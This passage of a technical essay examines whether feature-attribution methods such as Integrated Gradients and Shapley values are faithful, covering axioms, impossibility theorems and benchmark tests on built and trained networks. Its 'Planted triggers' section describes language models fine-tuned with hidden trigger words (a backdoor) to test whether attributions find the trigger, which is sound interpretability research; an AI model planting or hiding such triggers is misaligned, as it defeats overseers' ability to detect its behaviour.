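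| Corner | Weight in $\mu_1$ | Weight in $\mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $-\tfrac13$ | $-\tfrac13$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $+\tfrac13$ | $-\tfrac23$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $-\tfrac23$ | $+\tfrac13$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $+\tfrac23$ | $+\tfrac23$ |

These are signed measures of the kind that Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe, and they change whenever the removal probabilities change. A user who chooses the comparison distribution therefore also chooses the measure, though less visibly. Someone who already prefers IG or the Shapley value can pick comparisons under which it scores best.

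A defender of optimisation can reply that the comparisons needn't be arbitrary, because when attribution scores have a particular use, that use determines which altered inputs count. Suppose a credit bureau knows how often each kind of entry in its files is wrong, and applicants want to know roughly how much a correction would change their credit score. The bureau's records supply the distribution of shifts. Applicants can't run the lender's model, so a short list of numbers they can add up is useful to them, and squared error is a reasonable penalty for a bad forecast. The attribution with the least infidelity is then the best list to give them. Its scores don't add up to the difference from some baseline, but applicants don't need that sum to predict the effect of a correction.

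I think the reply works here because the comparisons come from records that don't depend on the scores. The bureau could test the list fairly by fitting it to last year's pattern of corrections and checking its forecasts on this year's. If the lender chose which corrections to count after seeing the scores, it could steer the result as easily as by choosing a baseline. Whether the reply works also depends on what the applicant wants to know. Someone who asks why the lender refused them needs a comparison with successful applicants, not a forecast of what happens after a correction.

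The image metrics are harder to defend this way, because nobody looking at a photograph or a brain scan plans to replace its highest-scoring pixels with a neutral colour. Yeh and colleagues sensibly remove whole squares instead of scattered pixels, since the neighbours of a missing pixel reveal most of what it showed. That makes the test more informative about the model, but it doesn't connect the comparisons to anything a user intends to do.

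Even when the intended use determines which comparisons matter, the best list of scores may still give poor forecasts. If the three removals in the running example are the corrections that matter, every forecast from $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ misses by a third of the actual change, and no other pair of scores has a lower mean squared error. Whoever issues the scores should report that error too, because applicants cannot work it out from the scores alone.

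## Why satisfying axioms does not prove faithfulness

A proof that a method satisfies the right axioms might seem to make such an error report unnecessary. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A faithful attribution must satisfy certain axioms.
2. Only one method satisfies them.
3. Therefore that method is faithful.

Without such an argument, a uniqueness theorem gives no reason to trust the scores. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) observes that the usual theoretical defence of game-theoretic attributions is the set of axioms that characterises the Shapley value, but that how to interpret this value as a measure of importance remains ambiguous.

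### Testing the premises

Whether a faithful attribution must satisfy an axiom depends on what the scores are meant to describe. The dummy axiom is hard to dispute for any scores that describe the model's behaviour. Linearity is more open to dispute. It suits scores that describe average effects, because the effects of two models add up when the models are added. But a safety engineer may want each score to be the largest change in output that the feature can cause. With $x_1$ between 0 and 1, that score is 1 for the model $x_1$ and also 1 for the model $-x_1$. The sum of the two models is always zero, so its correct score is 0, while linearity requires the score to be 2.

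Completeness is the most doubtful of the three. It assumes that the change in output can be divided among individual features, with no separate term for their joint effect. In the running example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, it rules out the scores $(1,1)$, the only ones that correctly predict the effect of removing each feature alone. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with the same input and baseline, the correct predictions would be $(0,0)$, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 1.

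The second premise is true only relative to a list of axioms, and different lists single out different methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four lists for IG. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a new method, which uses only each feature's effect when it is added alone to the baseline and when it alone is removed from the full input. The method averages the two effects, then divides the difference between the total and the sum of these averages equally among the features with at least one nonzero effect. For 512 features, it needs about a thousand model outputs per reference, while the exact Shapley value needs $2^{512}$. For four or more features, it is the only method that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and three further conditions, one of which limits how many outputs the method may use.

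Take $f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$, with all four features going from 0 to 1. IG and the Shapley value both give

$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,1\right)$$

while the new method gives $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac78)$. The fourth feature adds exactly 1 to the output whatever the others do, so a score of $\tfrac78$ is plainly wrong as a statement of its effect. The method can give this score because linearity is not on its list. Hiraki and colleagues present it as a fast substitute for the Shapley value, and nobody would argue that a faithful attribution has to be cheap. But if being the only survivor were enough, their method and IG would both be faithful to a model on which they disagree.

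Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Together they show that if a faithful attribution exists, it is the survivor. They don't show that one exists. Suppose the scores claim to predict removals, where removing a set of features means setting them to their baseline values, and the predicted drop is the sum of their scores. In the running example, the output drops by 1 if we remove the first feature, the second, or both. Faithful scores would need

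$$a_1 = 1, \qquad a_2 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 = 1$$

and no two numbers do this. IG still satisfies all its axioms on this model and still gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. An accurate account of the three removals would need a separate number for the joint effect, which a list with one score per feature has no room for.

### Where the inference succeeds

Additive models are the exception. If $f(z) = f_1(z_1) + \dots + f_d(z_d)$, the axioms in Friedman's theorem leave no freedom, and each feature gets the change in its own term:

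$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

Taimeskhanov and Garreau state the case of a single term as a proposition and take it as a sign that the axioms are very restrictive. For additive models, the same result is a strength, because removing a set of features changes only those features' terms, so the attribution scores predict the effect of every removal exactly. A lender whose credit score is the sum of a curve for income and a curve for repayment history can rely on any method in Friedman's family, no matter how nonlinear the curves are.

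Conversely, if the scores predict every removal exactly, then the output after any removal is $f(x)$ minus the sum of the removed features' scores, so the model is additive at every point that mixes input values with baseline values. If the model is not additive at these points, no attribution method can produce scores that predict every removal exactly.

With $d$ features there are $2^d - 1$ possible removals, and completeness checks only the one that removes every feature. For ten features, that leaves 1,022 removals unchecked. The Shapley value maps the 1,023 drops in output linearly to ten scores, so the drops can change in at least 1,013 independent ways without changing any score.

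Two features are enough to see how much this hides. Consider the family of models

$$f_c(x_1,x_2) = c\,(x_1+x_2) + (1-2c)\,x_1x_2$$

again with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The features are interchangeable and the output goes from 0 to 1, so every complete and symmetric method gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. IG and the Shapley value agree, and a user might take their agreement as reassurance.

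| $c$ | Model | Scores | Drop when one feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1x_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 1 |
| ½ | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | ½ |
| 1 | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $3(x_1+x_2)-5x_1x_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | −2 |

Removing one feature can destroy the whole output, leave it alone or triple it, and the scores are the same every time.

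### Guessing a model's behaviour from its scores

Additivity guarantees nothing about the effects of changes that stop short of the baseline or go past the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, under the theorem's assumptions, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting these effects.

A user wants to know how the model behaves near an input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's credit score. The user sees the attribution $a$ but not the model, and decides for "lower" with probability $h(a)$. Specificity is the user's chance of being right in the worst case among models where the output rises. Sensitivity is the same for models where it falls. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin, fair or biased, gets a total of exactly 1. The theorem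 is that for every rule $h$,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

provided that the class of possible models is rich enough. Bilodeau and colleagues call this condition moderate, and neural networks meet it easily. It is enough, for instance, that the class contains piecewise linear functions of one feature.

Suppose there is a single baseline with income 0, the applicant's income is 3, and two models use only income $z$. The first outputs $z$. The second outputs $2z$ up to $z=2$ and $6-z$ after that. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 3 at the applicant's income, so in both cases income gets a score of 3 and every other feature gets zero. But a raise would increase the first model's output and lower the second's. Since the scores are identical, the user decides for "lower" with the same probability $h$ in both cases. Specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and sensitivity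 at most $h$.

This depends on a strong form of linearity, in which each feature's score in an additive model depends only on its own term. Linearity as used so far guarantees this only together with the dummy axiom. Without that axiom, a method could take the slope at the input, add it to the first feature's score and subtract it from the second's. The method would still be complete and linear, but its scores would reveal the slope.

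The same construction applies to two practical tasks that Bilodeau and colleagues study. One is recourse, as in the income example, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better decision. The other is finding spurious features, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose the output is the same with the tag at its baseline brightness and at its actual brightness, but drops sharply if the tag is dimmed slightly. The tag then gets a score of zero even though the diagnosis depends on it. Conversely, a feature can have a high score even though the output has levelled off and small changes to the feature no longer affect it.

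Taimeskhanov and Garreau's later summary of the theorem is close. They write that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score does not establish that the feature is important for the prediction. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem does not show this, and the claim is false because IG and the Shapley value satisfy both.

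Nor does the theorem show that scores from trained networks are usually worthless. It concerns the worst case over a class of models, and the second income model, with its sudden turn, may be unlike anything that training produces. Ruling out such turns makes the scores informative again. Suppose the model depends on income alone, the applicant's income is a distance $D$ above the baseline, and the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of income. The average slope on the way is $a/D$, and the slope at the input can fall short of it by at most $MD/2$. So whenever

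$$a > \tfrac12 MD^2$$

a small raise must increase the output. For the applicant with $D=3$ and $a=3$, any $M$ below $\tfrac23$ is enough. The premise that does the work here is a fact about the model, and no axiom for attribution methods can provide it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. It also proves an error bound for this approach. In the applicant's case, someone with access to the model could enter a higher income and look at the result. This is better than inferring the answer from a score, at least when the user knows which change they want to test.

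### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, challenge the Shapley value in another way, using small classifiers whose behaviour they can list in full. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their input values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

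Their example is a decision tree with four on–off features. It outputs 1 when the first feature is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise. The input has all four features off, so the output is 0. Keeping the last three off guarantees that output, and the first feature can then take any value, so the first feature is irrelevant and the other three are relevant. The Shapley scores, with all 16 inputs as equally likely references, are

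$$(0.172,\; -0.120,\; -0.120,\; -0.120)$$

The irrelevant feature, which is the first one, has the largest score in absolute value. It gets credit because holding it off doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The output is 1 for 3 of the 16 inputs, and the first feature is off in all 3.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on–off features, with 16 inputs each. They emphasise the share of functions that have a problem at one or more inputs. Dividing their counts by the total of 1,048,544 cases gives much lower rates for the more serious problems:

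| Problem | Functions with the problem somewhere | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can score irrelevant features higher than relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Most Boolean functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so this could happen more or less often in trained models.

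Marques-Silva and Huang conclude from such cases that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". This conclusion assumes that if the scores capture importance correctly, they should correspond closely to the features that a formal explanation selects. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states this assumption openly, but a defender of the Shapley value can reject it. The first feature of the tree does affect the output at other inputs, so the scores do not violate the dummy axiom. Relevance concerns what would guarantee this prediction, whereas the score concerns how this input differs from the average over the references, so a feature can matter for one and not the other.

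Relevance also has no degrees. For example, a model with 30 on–off features might copy the first feature on every input except the one where only the first is on. For an input with every feature on, fixing the first almost guarantees the output. A full guarantee requires fixing one more feature, and any of the other 29 will do, so all 30 are relevant. The Shapley value gives each of those 29 less than a billionth, which describes the model better for nearly every purpose.

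Still, the examples do refute one common reading of the scores, that changing the highest-scoring feature will change the prediction. In the tree, the first feature has the highest score, but changing it leaves the prediction the same. Averaging can even give a score of zero to the only feature that can change the output by itself. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is on. When $x_1$ is off, it outputs 0 if $x_2$ is on and 4 if $x_2$ is off. At the input with both features on, turning off $x_1$ changes the output from 1 to 0, while turning off $x_2$ changes nothing. If all four inputs are equally likely as references, fixing $x_1$ first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, and fixing it second raises the average from 0.5 to 1. These two effects cancel, and the scores are $(0,-\tfrac12)$.

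One response is to keep the Shapley value but change the worth assigned to each set of features, which *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out the user has to define. If we replace the average output with a worth of 1 for sets that guarantee the prediction and 0 for all others, the Shapley scores for the tree become $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the irrelevant feature gets zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) also proposes alternative scores in response to the examples. The game-theoretic axioms hold for both the old and new scores, so they can't determine which to use.

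*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the standard use of Shapley values in explanation as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### One ranking for many models

Caraker and colleagues claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. The claim is narrower than it sounds because its terms have special meanings. Stable means that retraining with a different random seed does not change the ranking. Complete means that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other. This differs from the completeness axiom, which requires scores to sum to the change in output.

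If two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Unless a single ranking for both models ties the two features, it will be wrong about one of the models. For example, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. The models $3x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+3x_2$ make the same predictions on every case in the data, but at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ their attribution scores are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$.

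Each of these attributions is exactly right about its own model, so the theorem limits rankings that many models share. Caraker and colleagues accept this, writing that their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the values correctly for each model. The proof also assumes that a model's own scores show which feature the model relies on more, so we can't use it to test that assumption.

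Caraker and colleagues report this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, they derive that when two features have correlation $\rho$, the dominant one gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, or 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. This result assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which gives interchangeable features equal attributions.

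Whether averaging over models trained with different seeds helps depends on the question. It helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, because the answer should not depend on the seed. A refused loan applicant, however, was refused using the one model that the lender deployed. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose notices name income or the ratio of debt to income depending on the seed, and compare this to a coin flip. But if the deployed model relies on income, a notice that names income is accurate, while an average over 24 models that were not used on the application is not. The applicant may fairly complain that chance decided which model the lender used, but an attribution method cannot change that.

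### What axioms are good for

Violating an axiom can show that a method is unfaithful, even though satisfying one does not prove that it is faithful. The entropy-regularised version of IG violated the dummy axiom by giving 42% of the credit to a feature that had no effect on the model's output. A quick test on a two-feature model can reveal this fault, and no benchmark score outweighs it for a user who needs to know which features the model uses. Additive models are useful for such tests because the right answer is known. If a method gets $x_1 + x_2$ wrong, there is little reason to trust it on a deep network. However, the axiom has to suit the claim being tested. The gradient, for example, violates completeness but still correctly describes the effect of small changes.

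The dummy axiom requires a feature that the model never uses to score zero, so a non-zero score proves that the model depends on that feature somewhere. For example, if an auditor computes the marginal score for sex exactly and it is non-zero, the program must read that column. But a zero score does not prove that the model ignores a feature, as the X-ray tag shows.

Axioms also make assumptions open to dispute. A user who thinks a squared term should not get double credit can see which of IG's axioms to reject, but someone who picked a method because it did well on a deletion test has no comparable statement to accept or reject. Completeness, once proved, also holds for future models and data, while a good result on seven image classifiers is evidence about those seven.

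### What a proof of faithfulness would contain

To prove that scores are faithful, one has to specify what they imply about the model's behaviour, which altered inputs this covers, and how large the error can be. Recent work instead bounds the difference between one attribution and another. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) bound how far an attribution can be from gradient times input, and Hiraki and colleagues bound how far their scores can be from the Shapley value. We can draw conclusions about the model from these bounds only if the attribution used for comparison has a guarantee of its own.

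A guarantee for removals is not hard to derive. Let the claim be that when a set $S$ of features goes to its baseline values, the output drops by the sum of their scores. Write $\Delta(S)$ for the actual drop, and let $M_{ij}$ be the largest size of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ in the box between baseline and input. For smooth models, IG and the Shapley value both satisfy

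$$\Bigl|\sum_{i\in S} a_i - \Delta(S)\Bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\notin S} M_{ij}\,|x_i-x'_i|\,|x_j-x'_j|$$

For IG, both the predicted and the actual drop add up the effects of moving the features in $S$ from baseline to input. The other features move at the same time in the prediction but stay at their input values in the actual drop. On average over the line, each of these other features is half its total change away from its input value, which produces the factor ½. For the Shapley value, the factor is ½ because feature $j$ comes after feature $i$ half the time in a random order. All other mixtures in Friedman's family satisfy the bound with 1 in place of ½.

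The bound is zero for additive models and, as completeness requires, when $S$ contains every feature. In the running example, the mixed derivative is at most 2, so the bound for removing one feature is 1. The actual errors are $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$ for IG, and $\tfrac12$ for either feature with the Shapley value.

Suppose a lender can show that no two of its ten factors interact by more than 0.1 on the log-odds scale, meaning that each product in the double sum is at most 0.1. The scores then predict the effect of resetting one factor to within 0.45, and of resetting five to within 1.25. These predictions are accurate enough to help an applicant who missed the threshold by 2, but probably not one who missed it by 0.2. The lender has to derive the 0.1 bound from its model, which is easy if the model is a sum of curves plus a few small interaction terms, but very hard if it is a deep network.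 For networks with ReLU units, the mixed derivatives don't exist at the creases.

Where the model is too complicated for such a proof, sampling can replace it. Fix the scores, choose a distribution of altered inputs and a tolerance, draw $n$ altered inputs independently, and count how often the forecast misses by more than the tolerance. If the observed share of misses is $\hat p$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share is no more than

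$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For example, a credit bureau's records of past corrections could supply the altered inputs for one applicant's file. If the forecasts miss by more than 0.5 in 20 out of 1,000 draws, the true miss rate is at most 5.9%, with 95% confidence. The calculation uses no axioms, so it works for any list of scores, even an invented one. The bound applies only to the corrections in the records, the chosen tolerance and the current model. If the lender adjusts the scores after seeing the draws, or retrains the model, it needs new draws.

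## Tests of axiomatic methods on models

Researchers test attribution methods on models they already know something about, because sampling forecasts for one applicant's file doesn't show how a method performs on other models. They may have set the network's weights by hand, planted a behaviour during training, or changed part of a trained network and measured the effect. A poor result can mean that the method is wrong, that its measure suits a different question, or that the test checks something other than what the scores describe.

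### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built image networks so that they knew which pixels were relevant. Designing the data is not enough to know this, as they showed by training a network on two images. Each image had one object in the centre and another near the edge, and the network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. An attribution that ignored the central objects would therefore have been correct, but a benchmark based on the design of the data would have scored it as wrong.

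So Zhang and colleagues set the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with four coloured patches on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each patch colour, and outputs the probability that each colour is the most common. Pixels of the most common colour raise its probability, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and background pixels have no effect. The researchers also added channels that switch on at any colour not in the patches or background and disturb the counts, to imitate the odd behaviour trained networks often show on unfamiliar inputs.

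They compared the scores with the pixels known to be relevant using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how much of the known relevance the scores cover). IG scored below their pass mark of 0.5 with a black baseline, but passed with the true background colour, RGB (20, 20, 20), as the baseline. A person can hardly tell the two colours apart, but black is an unusual input for this network and triggers the extra channels.

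The network's output depends on whether the background is black or grey, and IG with a black baseline includes that effect in its scores. The failure therefore does not show that IG misdescribed the network, only that the baseline was unsuited to finding which patch pixels decide the answer.

The pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the baseline is the true background, background pixels have the same value in the baseline and the input, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ makes their attributions zero. If we ignore signs, precision is then perfect for any network, including one with random weights.

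DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values with rules based on DeepLIFT, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. It failed when they compared positive and negative scores separately, because it often gave relevant pixels the wrong sign. Either the approximation or the black baseline could have caused these errors, so the test does not show whether exact Shapley values would have them too.

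Another of their networks counts the white pixels on a black image and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Black is the true baseline, and both IG and DeepSHAP reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images. But the test rescales the scores so that the largest is 1, which hides errors in their size. With 100 white pixels the output is 10, and the pixels are interchangeable, so under completeness and symmetry each pixel scores 0.1, but removing one lowers the output by 1. With 90 white pixels the output is 0 and every score is zero, although removing any one white pixel raises the output to 29.

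Zhang and colleagues also used the main network to check the Deletion test and its counterpart, Insertion, which adds pixels in order of their scores instead of removing them. They ranked eight attribution methods on each test and against the known pixels. They report rank correlations with the known-pixel ranking of 0.02 for Insertion and 0.47 for Deletion, rising to 0.42 and 0.61 without the extra channels. The ranks in their appendix give lower values for the first pair, −0.36 and −0.19, so the exact figures are doubtful. In those ranks, IG comes seventh against the known pixels but first on both tests. Both tests probably favour IG because they replace pixels with black, which IG also used as its default baseline.

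### Features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. At the model's seventh layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a set of 32,768. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each represents one recognisable idea.

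They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP and IG to explain its output. They kept 116 features that had a non-zero weight in a linear probe and were active in at least 5% of a set of sentences. To measure a feature's effect, they increased its activation (called steering) and recorded how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

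The importance correlation compares the features' ranking by size of score with their ranking by size of effect. The directional correlation keeps the signs, so it also tests whether features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". Asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Scores | Importance, last token steered | Importance, all tokens steered | Direction, last token steered | Direction, all tokens steered |
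|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and IG, linear probe | 0.256* | 0.241* | −0.054 | 0.034 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.410* | 0.356* |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.279* | 0.210 | −0.157 | −0.005 |
| IG, nonlinear probe | 0.278* | 0.152 | −0.046 | 0.019 |

The scores describe features at the last token of the sentence, so steering only that token matches them more closely than steering every token. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered every token, the importance correlations for the nonlinear probe were no longer significant. But with 116 features, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.09, so correlation drops of 0.07 and 0.13 are not strong evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

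The near-zero directional result for the linear probe has a simple explanation. SHAP and IG are identical for a linear model, and the study averages them over 2,000 sentences. The score of feature $j$ is therefore

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss. Multiplying by it destroys the information in the sign of $w_j$. Steering measures what happens when a feature's activation rises, which depends on a slope, so the probe's weights are the natural forecast. SHAP and IG did badly on direction here because their averaged scores answer a different question.

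Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a given sentence and measured the effect on GPT-2's next word. The directional correlation between these effects and the linear probe's scores for that sentence was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. Even 0.144 is weak, but the scores explain the probe, while the effects are on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model, but a probe can detect sentiment from features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses a word. Even the linear probe's weights, which describe the probe exactly, reached only 0.410. The low correlations are therefore a reason not to use a probe's attributions to explain GPT-2, but they don't show that SHAP or IG misdescribed the probe.

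Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences for each of two tests. In one they added a short clause with a sentiment word, and in the other they deleted the only sentiment word. They then measured how often the scores ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. For SHAP scores for the individual sentence, the probability was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where chance is 0.5. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. But the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792 on additions, so that result may come from features that tend to change regardless of the sentence.

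### Ground truth that depends on the order

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, handcrafted small networks that each show one simple behaviour, and trained other networks on the same tasks. In one task the output is a weighted sum of the features. In another, a switch cancels the effect of a feature, and in a third, a switch changes a feature's weight. This table gives the mean squared error against the scores they treat as correct, using a sampling approximation for the Shapley value:

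| Task | IG, handcrafted | IG, trained | Shapley, handcrafted | Shapley, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Switch cancels a feature | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Switch changes a weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

On the handcrafted networks, the Shapley value performs best when the switch cancels a feature, and IG when the switch changes a weight. The results differ because Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by setting the features to zero in a fixed order, and they reverse that order between the two tasks.

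Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output unless a switch is on. Both are on, so the output is 0. Turning off the switch first raises the output by 1, and removing the feature then lowers it by 1. The benchmark uses this order, so it takes the correct scores to be 1 for the feature and −1 for the switch. In the opposite order neither step changes the output, so the correct scores would be $(0,0)$. On the handcrafted network, IG gives $(0,0)$ and the Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. Each of IG's scores is off by 1 under the benchmark's order, but both would be exactly right under the other. Lee and colleagues know how the network works, but they still had to choose a measure, and they put all its weight on one path.

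Some poor results in the benchmark come from the software. KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 on the cancelling switch, more than eight times that of the sampling method, although both estimate the same Shapley values. The cause is more likely too few samples than the linear fit that Lee and colleagues blame, because that fit recovers the Shapley values exactly when it includes every subset of features. Lee and colleagues traced a large DeepLIFT error to a fault in a popular library. Applying the method as its inventors recommend reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

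### Planted triggers

For language models, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions. Both always responded to the trigger, but the more aggressively tuned one solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about half for the other. The table shows the trigger's attribution as a share of all positive attribution:

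| Method | Version with its abilities intact | Aggressively tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

If the output depended only on the trigger, the dummy axiom would assign zero to every other word, so both IG and the exact Shapley value would score 1. IG's score of 0.040 therefore means the software integrated inaccurately, or other words affect the output somewhere along the path. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight line is unsuitable for text because it passes through blends of word vectors that don't correspond to any word. Even if the model responds only to the trigger in real prompts, it may respond to many other things along that line.

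*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a tolerance, and only if the model's training covered the altered states. An ordinary language model is not trained on blended word vectors. By this standard, IG's path through them is a poor basis for explaining such a model, even if the software computes the integral accurately.

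The results for the other version of the model are harder to interpret. Even the most direct method, removing one token at a time, gave the trigger less than 8% of the positive attribution, although the model responded to the trigger every time. The other methods' low scores are therefore weak evidence about their axioms.

A trigger's effect can also pass through features that do not control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to French when a planted trigger appears, and scored sparse-autoencoder features with gradient attribution, a simpler relative of IG. In late layers, a feature could score high because it helped produce the French words, even though changing it did not control the switch. The score correctly reflects the feature's contribution to the output and is misleading only if used to identify what sets off the behaviour.

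### Known circuits

Researchers also use IG to find circuits, the subsets of a model's connections that carry out a particular task. In edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, they score each connection by the effect of replacing its signal with the signal from an altered prompt, which serves as the baseline. *InterpBench* (2024) tested this method on 86 small networks built like language models, whose circuits were known. It found no statistically significant difference between this method and ACDC, a leading search method that tests connections by intervening on them. This is among the better results for methods based on IG.

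Software settings can change the measure without anyone intending it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that with a single integration step, one version of the method takes the gradient only at the altered prompt, so all the weight on the line is at the baseline. On the running example, $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both features would then score zero.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that the usual test for circuits can give a higher score to the worse of two circuits. The test keeps the circuit, replaces the signals on all other connections, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size by how often each matched the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, including the one based on IG,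 the usual test gave the higher score to the circuit that matched less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

The choice of replacement signals has a large effect on which circuit scores higher. Geng and colleagues edited a known circuit for comparing years and tested pairs of the edited versions. The worse version scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when the signals were zeros. They judged which version was better by also using signals from other prompts, but they counted matching answers, whereas the usual test compares whole probability distributions. Some reversals may therefore come from this difference in criteria. Still, a researcher who sees a low score for an IG circuit should try other replacement signals before blaming IG.

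### Disagreement on the same prediction

Researchers can measure how far methods disagree even without ground truth. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), LIME, KernelSHAP and IG frequently contradicted each other in that study.

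We can't tell from these figures how many of the methods were wrong. Sarpong and Commey propose first checking that two methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they fill in absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error. They count a difference as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these steps. The gap between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP usually doesn't qualify, because the gradient is a slope, while KernelSHAP gives each feature a share of a difference in output.

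*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to differences in how they treat interactions and correlated features. It divides the input space into regions where these differences matter less, so that the methods agree within each region. This suggests using disagreement as a diagnostic. If exact IG and Shapley scores with the same single baseline differ, the model cannot be additive, and at least one of the two sets of scores must be wrong about the effect of removing some feature.

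Agreement between methods is much less informative. On the nonlinear probe in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, the rank correlation was 0.617 between SHAP and IG, and 0.804 between IG and a gradient method. Yet none of the three had an importance correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. Methods that share a baseline and use the same gradients can easily agree while all of them fail to measure what the user wants to know.

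### From built networks to trained ones

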